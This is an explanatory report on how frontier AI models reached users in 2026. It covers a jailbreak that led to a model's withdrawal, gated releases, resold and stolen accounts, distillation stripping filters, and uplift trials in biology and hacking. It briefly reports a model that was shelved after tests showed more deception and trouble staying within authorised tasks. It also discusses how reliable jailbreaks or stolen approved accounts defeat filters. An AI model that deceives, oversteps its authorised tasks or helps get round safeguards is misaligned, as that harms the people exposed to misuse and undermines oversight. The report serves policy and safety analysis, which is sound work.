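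Anthropic considered this a minor failure. It tested weaker models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no help that they couldn't already get from other models.

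Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the problem. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers did with the method, not what a determined attacker might have done. But Anthropic's list of models that could match the result is specific enough for others to check, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

Another of Anthropic's objections, that the recalled model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", is less convincing because far fewer people had probably used it. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and the launch announcement offered it only on paid plans and through the API. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude as a whole had 245 million monthly users, including free users. Some people were presumably also using Fable 5 through other companies' products.

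On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a group of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company could release it to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5, with all its safeguards, remained unavailable for five more days. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if misuse depends on who has access, since the government could review a list of Mythos 5 users but not a list of everyone who might sign up for Fable 5.

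Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products and API on 1 July, nearly 19 days after its withdrawal. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

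A provider that doesn't know who its users are can withdraw a hosted model only crudely. In this episode, a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off American hospitals and software firms, and defenders lost access along with any attackers.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would probably have scored low on the first. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

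### Launches that begin with approved partners

Axios reported on 25 June 2026 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners got the preview the next day, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The partners used the model through the API and Codex. ChatGPT users had to wait, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

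OpenAI called its participation voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a system that let companies choose to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The request came less than two weeks after the government forced a rival to withdraw its best model, so refusing would have been risky.

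The general release followed on 9 July, after what Altman described as "many changes" and a collaborative exchange with the administration. The delay was shorter than the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and less than half of the 30 days the executive order allowed.

GPT-6 Astra also went first to approved organisations, this time for about a day. When OpenAI announced it on 3 September, it was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already slowed the release to do more safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and that OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to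 a small group of trusted testers.

The company promised that all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, as well as API customers, would get the model "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The next day, the head of Codex announced that the rollout had reached Plus, according to Notebookcheck.

A partner stage this short can help catch bugs and check that safeguards work under real use, but it gives everyone else little time to prepare. A bank that learned about Astra on the morning of 3 September would have had a few days at most before anyone with $20 could use the model, though not its most dangerous abilities.

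GPT-6.2 Astra had no public partner stage. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that subscribers and API customers got it on 17 November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. Both models reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Fable 5's launch price.

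OpenAI tightened its safeguards on cybersecurity requests to make up for this. It now relies on those safeguards, rather than on limiting access to a short list of users, to keep Critical abilities away from most people who could misuse them. If the safeguards fail, an attacker could use these abilities through an ordinary account.

Anthropic kept its two-track system through the autumn. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, for organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research and apply for access.

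OpenAI also restricts access to some of its models and agents. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a programme that offers life science laboratories at US universities up to 30 free accounts for a year but requires separate approval for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Some customers can use Daybreak Blue, a set of security models, only inside a tool that scans their code for weaknesses. When OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations, they weren't available to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

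### Shelved and paused releases

Some models never reach the public. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it because it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Reuters adds that the tests found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

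The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model that does badly in tests, at least when it has an alternative. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Subscribers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release the shelved model.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also delayed the first stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment.

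OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, while Anthropic paused general release over what users might do with a model, even one that behaves well. Fable 5.2 remains available, and the pause doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using a new model internally or giving it to vetted organisations.

How much the pause helps depends on what people outside the company learn during it. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before it released a similar model to the public, so software makers knew what was coming and some could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own software. If Anthropic keeps a new model secret during the pause, only its own staff and partners can prepare. The pause also applies to only one company, so a competitor can release a similarly capable model at any time.

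### Why the same name can mean different models

Only paying ChatGPT users could use the strongest version of GPT-4, and "GPT-4" meant roughly the same thing to all of them. By October 2026, "GPT-6" in ChatGPT could mean any of three models. Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, while Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol. Users who chose the "Pro" setting on the more expensive plans got GPT-6 Astra.

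The $20 Plus subscription included Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks, but not in ordinary chats. Notebookcheck told readers who couldn't find Astra there that nothing was wrong with their accounts. In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI described the model as "rolling out in phases to everyone", but a month later free users were getting Luna.

Version numbers also don't reliably show which model is the flagship. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra came out, but GPT-6.1 Astra never did, so the flagship available to customers in late October was GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6.1 Sol had a higher number.

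Users may not be able to tell which version of a model they are getting, even from its full name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation, while Work and Codex kept a different version. GPT-5.5 came out in a paid version in April 2026, but GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for everyone in May, as NDTV reports. Anthropic's names distinguish safeguards more clearly, since Fable and Mythos are the same model with different limits, but a Fable 5 user who asked about a virus still got an answer from Opus 4.8.

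The gap between free and paid models matters less for some tasks than for others. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail, answers containing an error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone checking a tax rule on the free plan was therefore much less likely to get an answer with an error than before, and only slightly more likely to get one than a subscriber.

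In August, OpenAI also began giving free users unlimited text chats with the new model, Luna, and a button that lets it reason for longer. Previously, free users who sent many messages ran into a limit. The Decoder sums up the change as more chats with a weaker model.

Access has therefore split by type of user. Help with ordinary tasks has become more widely available, and free users can have as much of it as they want. Paying customers get stronger models sooner than they did in 2023. In 2023, OpenAI guarded the most sensitive abilities mainly by training GPT-4 to refuse. Access to such abilities now often also depends on a person's employer, profession or nationality.

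The split between free and paid users offers little protection against misuse, because a subscription costs less than almost any other expense of a serious crime. The split between ordinary and approved users could offer much more. That depends on whether users can get past the classifiers, and whether people a developer would reject can get the model another way, such as through a stolen account or a reseller.

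## API traffic and the access that official figures miss

Counts of weekly users probably leave out people who use a model through another company's product, such as a retailer's customer service bot. For this kind of use, developers publish the number of tokens their APIs process, which has grown much faster than the number of users.

### How much text the APIs process

OpenAI (2025) put its API traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.64 trillion a day. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* gives 8 billion a minute for the same event, which is probably a mistake, since a transcript and a live blog of Sam Altman's speech both have 6 billion.

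Accounts of the speech also differ on the figure for 2023. In the transcript on Coconote, a note-taking service, Altman recalls "about 300 million tokens per minute", but Willison noted down 200 million while listening. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* describes a 20-fold rise, which fits 300 million, whereas the rise from 200 million would be 30-fold. The 300 million figure is therefore more likely, though the transcript contains errors.

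Over the same two years, ChatGPT's weekly users rose eightfold, from 100 million to 800 million. API traffic therefore grew 2.5 to 3.75 times as much as the chat product's audience. Traffic is harder to compare with the number of developers because OpenAI changed what it counted. The 2023 figure of 2 million covered weekly users, while the 2025 figure of 4 million covered everyone who had ever built something with OpenAI's models. Even if all 4 million were still active, traffic per developer had risen at least tenfold.

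OpenAI (2026) reports that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day, by 31 March 2026. This was two and a half times as much as six months earlier. Google's figures for customers who use its models directly through the API are similar.

| Date | OpenAI, tokens a minute | Google, tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 200 or 300 million | – |
| October 2025 | 6 billion | 7 billion |
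| March and April 2026 | Over 15 billion | Over 16 billion |
| July 2026 | – | About 22 billion |
| October 2026 | – | Nearly 32 billion |

Google's numbers come from Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025), Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The latest come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

Google also reports a much larger monthly total for all its services, including office software and the processing of images, video and audio. Value the Markets' *Google's Token Processing* traces this total from 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 480 trillion in May 2025, about 1.3 quadrillion that October and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The API processed 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or about 300 trillion that month, less than a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably came from AI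 features Google had added to products people already used.

The number of tokens Google processes each month doesn't closely follow the number of users. VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary* puts the total at 980 trillion in July 2025, twice the figure for May. From July to October it rose by only a third, while monthly users of the Gemini app went from 450 million to over 650 million.

### Why tokens are not people or tasks

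Most of the tokens that companies count are probably input rather than output. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* quotes a February 2024 post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 93 million tokens a minute across all its products. Three months earlier, the API alone had been processing 200 or 300 million tokens a minute. The two figures are consistent only if "processing" includes the text that customers send in.

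In October 2024 Altman announced a 50-fold increase in token volume "across our systems" since the previous November. Epoch AI points out that the number of users had only about tripled in that time, so volume per user may have risen by up to 20 times, but it also warns that he didn't specify which tokens he meant. The increase can't refer to API volume as OpenAI measured it a year later. A 50-fold rise from 300 million would have brought that volume to 15 billion by late 2024, but it was 6 billion in October 2025.

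Reasoning adds tokens without adding users or questions. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one API, lists GPT-6.1 Terra Pro as GPT-6.1 Terra with a different setting. It warns customers that the Pro setting uses far more reasoning tokens, so a typical request costs several times as much. A customer who switches to Pro can therefore multiply their token traffic while asking the same questions.

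Agents add even more traffic, because a model normally has to reread the whole history of a task before each new step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of documents and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens of results and notes. The text grows to 60,000 tokens, but the model reads about 1.7 million in total. *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a price of 20 cents per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, after an 80% cut. At that price, reading 1.7 million tokens would cost about 35 cents, so customers have little reason to avoid the rereading.

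Traffic can also fall while a model gets more done, so a drop in tokens doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less useful. OpenAI improved how GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and managed its context on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Some agents work when nobody is using them. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which look for ways to help their owner in the background, using tools that can read the owner's connected apps but can't send messages or change anything. At the same launch, OpenAI introduced a setting that runs GPT-6 Astra at up to 300 tokens a second. An agent writing at that speed for 24 hours would produce about 26 million tokens, or 19 million words.

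*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation already uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An earlier post by Friar, the company's finance chief, attributes 99.8% of weekly output tokens "across OpenAI" to agentic work through its coding tool, Codex. That figure almost certainly describes employees rather than customers, because the sentence goes on to discuss the company's finance team.

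One of those employees uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is 2.3 million a minute, thousands of times faster than anyone can read. About 130 people using tokens at that rate would have matched all of OpenAI's API traffic in November 2023.

The American Bazaar reported that Altman compared this employee with the average person in the world, who he estimated uses about 100,000 tokens a month. That average looks too low, because it implies a total of 820 trillion tokens a month for 8.2 billion people, and Google alone processed 3.2 quadrillion in May. The implied total is much closer to the volume on OpenAI's own API, about 650 trillion a month in March. In any case, an average is of little use when one person can use a million times as much.

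Large companies account for much of the traffic too. Google reported in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that 330 cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in twelve months, and that 35 of them had passed 10 trillion. Together, the 330 customers therefore processed at least 645 trillion tokens, about as many as OpenAI's entire API would have processed in 75 days at its October 2025 rate.

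The growth in tokens is good evidence that some people and companies use AI far more intensively than they did. It is consistent with the surveys in which most workers use AI for a small part of their jobs, since a few thousand heavy users can raise the total even if everyone else's use stays the same. The totals are nearly useless for measuring misuse, because a dangerous answer may be a few hundred words long, while a harmless coding agent uses millions of tokens in an afternoon.

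### How quickly API customers change models

API customers choose their own model, and OpenRouter's public data show how quickly they move to a new one. Epoch AI looked at weekly traffic to Anthropic's models in 2025 and found that nearly all paid use shifted to the newest model within two months. Epoch AI thinks this is largely because customers can plug a new model into their existing software almost immediately.

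By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model, was still the most used Gemini model on OpenRouter after Google had released several versions of Gemini 2.5, although its share of Gemini tokens fell from 100% to under 50% within about a month. Customers with simple, repetitive work probably had little reason to pay for a better model.

Google has seen faster changes with its larger models. Alphabet reported in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that Gemini 3 Pro had, since its launch, processed on average three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that compares the two models over the same weeks, Gemini 3 Pro had about three quarters of their combined traffic. But Google may have meant 2.5 Pro's traffic before 3 Pro came out, in which case the figure shows growth and is little evidence of switching.

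A model's share of tokens can exaggerate how many customers have switched to it, because the share also rises if the model writes longer answers or if new customers choose it while existing customers stay with older models. But growth alone can't explain what happened with Anthropic's models. If traffic grew by 40% in three months, as Google's recently did, and all the additional tokens went to the newest model, that model would still have only 29% of the total.

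OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the market, because they have chosen a service whose main attraction is that changing models takes one line of code. A bank or an insurer is more likely to buy directly from the developer or through a cloud company, and to test a new model for weeks before letting customers use it. Two months is therefore probably too short an estimate for the whole API market.

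It may be too long for a lone attacker, who resembles OpenRouter's smaller customers much more than a bank.

### People who use a model through someone else's product

OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* names the code editor Cursor and the food delivery company DoorDash among OpenAI's customers. Analytics India Magazine discusses a list of companies that have each used more than a trillion OpenAI tokens. The list includes the language-learning app Duolingo, the online shop platform Shopify and the phone company T-Mobile, and most of the others aren't AI companies either. By September 2026 OpenAI had 2.5 million business customers, according to Friar.

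Nobody publishes the number of people reached by products that use frontier models through APIs. The number must be very large, but adding it to ChatGPT's total would count many people twice and combine very different kinds of access. Someone practising Spanish in a language app may get a frontier model's corrections without being able to ask it anything else, whereas a programmer using a code editor can often give the model almost any task.

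OpenAI has begun to connect some of this use to people's own accounts. A feature it launched in September lets people sign in to 16 partners' products with ChatGPT and use their ChatGPT allowance there, so OpenAI can see who they are. With another launch, however, an employee on a business plan can bring ChatGPT into a Slack conversation, where colleagues without their own ChatGPT accounts can give it information and change what it produces.

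When a company builds an ordinary product on an API, the model developer knows which company is paying and can read the requests, subject to their agreement, but generally doesn't know who typed them. If one of a product's million users tries to misuse it, the developer may be unable to ban that person without the company's help, and cutting off the product would punish everyone else. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on how carefully the company checks its own users.

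### Resold and stolen access

Amazon and Google resell models with the developer's permission. Unauthorized sellers rent out accounts they have opened or trade in other people's logins and API keys. Their customers include people who want a lower price, live in countries the developer doesn't serve, or would rather not give their name. Attackers were using resold access by autumn 2026.

Resold and stolen accounts make the official figures wrong. Fifty people sharing a resold account look like one busy customer. The statistics attribute a thief's use of a stolen account to its owner and the owner's country. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people get access in these ways, because a developer that could identify all the accounts would close them.

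Resale lets people get around checks on who the user is, but it doesn't remove the safeguards on the model. Requests still go to the developer's servers, where the same filters screen them. If someone rents an ordinary Fable account, for example, their biology questions still go to a weaker model. A stolen account at an organisation approved for Mythos would be far more dangerous, because approval unlocks the stronger abilities. The security of gated access therefore depends both on whom the developer approves and on how well those few hundred organisations protect their passwords.

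Buyers also take risks. They can't easily tell whether the seller is giving them the model they paid for or a cheaper one, and the seller may be able to read everything they type. A careful criminal might therefore prefer to run a weaker model on their own computer.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can acquire some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation), without obtaining the original model itself. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms generally forbid competitors from doing so.

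In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was doing this, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These numbers give an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could reach through legitimate use. The campaigns would also be too small to notice in any published total. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, which OpenAI's API was processing in under six minutes in October 2025.

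How much the three companies gained is uncertain. They needed capable models of their own before they could learn much from Claude's answers, and they do a great deal of original research. Anthropic also competes with them and has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress how much they gained from Claude.

Distillation matters for misuse because it can pass an ability on to people who never had an account with the original developer. The filters around a hosted model are mostly separate software, so a new model trained on the hosted model's answers doesn't inherit them. The new model's safety depends on the choices of its maker, and if the maker publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it.

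### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones have ranged from a few months to almost two years. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models had taken between 5 and 22 months to match the best closed ones, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

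These estimates predate Mythos Preview and the models that followed it, and the lag may have changed since. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that cheaper open models, several from China, have put pressure on OpenAI's prices, so businesses evidently consider open models good enough for some work. But a company can save money by using an open model for routine tasks even if that model is a year behind on difficult ones.

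The lag measures how long an open model takes to match the test score of an earlier hosted model. If the lag is three months, a particular ability may still arrive sooner or later than that. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and it may still do poorly on long tasks that the tests don't cover. For a single narrow task there may be no lag. Anthropic found, for example, that much weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

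The lag before an open-weight equivalent appears is counted from public release, which can come months after a capability first exists. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, and the public got a model of the same class on 9 June. If an open-weight equivalent took three months from the public release, it would arrive in September, and if it took seven, in January 2027. Counted from the first internal use, those waits would be more than six months and more than ten. The adaptation window therefore looks several months longer or shorter depending on the starting date. The September and January dates illustrate the arithmetic and aren't a forecast.

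### The order in which access arrives

Hosted access, resale and open weights usually reach people one after another, and each leaves the developer with less control.

| Route | Usual start | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | Launch day | Check identity, filter requests, close the account, withdraw the model |
| Resold or stolen account | Soon after launch | Filter requests, withdraw the model, close accounts it detects |
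| Open-weight model of similar ability | Months later | Nothing, if another company made it |

Resale can begin almost as soon as there are accounts to sell, or even before the public launch if someone steals access from an approved partner. A person whom the developer would have turned away may therefore wait only days for access, and from then on the filters are the public's main protection. Delaying general release helps keep this person out only if there are few enough partner accounts to guard.

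Once a model's weights are public, anyone who can run it can do so without filters. The largest open models need servers that most individuals can't afford, but cloud companies rent out such servers by the hour, and services like OpenRouter sell access to open models that other firms host. Those firms can screen requests, but a customer who dislikes one firm's rules can use the same model through another.

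## How much help the models give to people attempting harm

Someone with access to a model still has to get something useful out of it. Researchers measure misuse uplift by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. Other tests measure what a model can do without a human user.

The results are easy to misread because they measure three different things. Unrestricted capability is what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. The uplift from the released version is what an ordinary user gains from the product with its filters, account checks and usage limits in place. The uplift for a skilled attacker is what a model adds for someone who could already do much of the work. A model that can break into a company's network by itself may give an ordinary user almost no help in doing so if its filters work, and may add little for an expert who would have got in anyway.

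### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, tested this that summer with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, also produced the estimates of how many people would attempt a biological attack.

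The participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a type doctors use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

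The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial's result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

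Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the central three by about a third. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that would be two extra successes per hundred people, with a plausible range from two fewer to nine more.

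*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The respondents predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both groups did worse than predicted, so the respondents had overestimated the beginners as well as the AI.

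### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reached a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

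AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times its level without AI, but people with AI still got most of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

That is still a large effect, because the questions were very hard. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that some participants ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

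AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They think this removed much of AI's advantage, since participants only had to interpret the paper and not find it. Mistakes in the task's setup make this result less reliable than the others.

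### Why the two results differ

Laboratory work takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The people in the computer study also started with a well-formed question, often written by an expert. In the laboratory, a beginner whose cells were dying first had to notice the problem and work out what to ask, and might then not recognise a wrong answer. When participants had to assemble DNA, for example, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

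The results also depend on how each study measured success. The laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three central tasks, while the computer study gave credit for each correct answer. Suppose AI raised the chance of success in each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three would nearly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%. But in groups the size of Active Site's, about five people would succeed without AI and nine or ten with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

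The studies are therefore compatible. Models from mid-2025 gave novices much better answers, but those answers helped them only a little, if at all, to finish complicated laboratory work. Active Site's trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. If this is right, the Active Site result gives little information about the science graduates who account for much of the added risk in Righetti's model.

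The main models in both studies are out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models of that generation. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Developers' own trials

Developers test newer models mostly with small groups and written plans. For a 2025 trial, Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that one group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The indicator lists only Anthropic, of the seven companies it compares, as having run such a trial. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's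 trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with help from Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a summary of the model's safety evaluations, reports that their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. None of them produced a complete protocol. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't measure how much AI helps someone who would otherwise have none. Progress between models also wasn't steady, since people using Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures.

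On the virology test from the computer study, Mythos Preview alone scored 57.4%, about twice what novices scored using 2025 models. People using Mythos Preview might score lower than it does alone, as novices often did with the earlier models.

Anthropic also asked experts to rate how much Mythos Preview would help. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a companion summary, reports a median rating of 2 out of 4, which stood for "force multiplier", and no ratings of 4. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background in making chemical or biological weapons. The model hadn't crossed CB-2, a higher threshold that concerns expert-level work, partly because it was poor at judging what was feasible. Anthropic made the CB-1 decision as a precaution, based on several kinds of evidence, because no trial had shown beginners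 making anything dangerous.

Most of these trials compare AI with the internet alone, although attackers can now also use other AI models. Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection tested whether it gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The test was small and covered only written plans, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

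### A simulated company network

A capable enough AI model can carry out a cyberattack itself by entering commands into a computer, so its user's lack of skill matters much less than it does in lab work, which the model can't physically do for a novice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest range so far in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

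| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Progress has been very fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, though AISI reports that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI designed its earlier ranges with a vulnerable path for models to find. It included none in Zero Energy, which took five months to build and followed many recommended security practices, so the models had to find weaknesses its designers had missed. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

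This is strong evidence of unrestricted capability, but it comes from a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes show that it can reliably break into Zero Energy, which doesn't mean it could break into other companies. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. In a real company, security staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out.

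Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether models could find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. At each of these levels, its success rate was at least about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These results are for GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

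AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests and says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards active, as they are in the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likewise says that members of the public can't simply aim the released model at a real company and expect it to break in.

A cost of $168 is unlikely to stop a criminal who hopes to extort a company. The filters are a bigger obstacle, partly because an attack needs many requests and they all have to get through. If a filter missed 95% of harmful requests and an attack needed 50 of them, the chance of all 50 getting through would be about 8%. But this assumes that the chance of a miss is independent for each request, and someone who found a reliable jailbreak could use it to get them all through.

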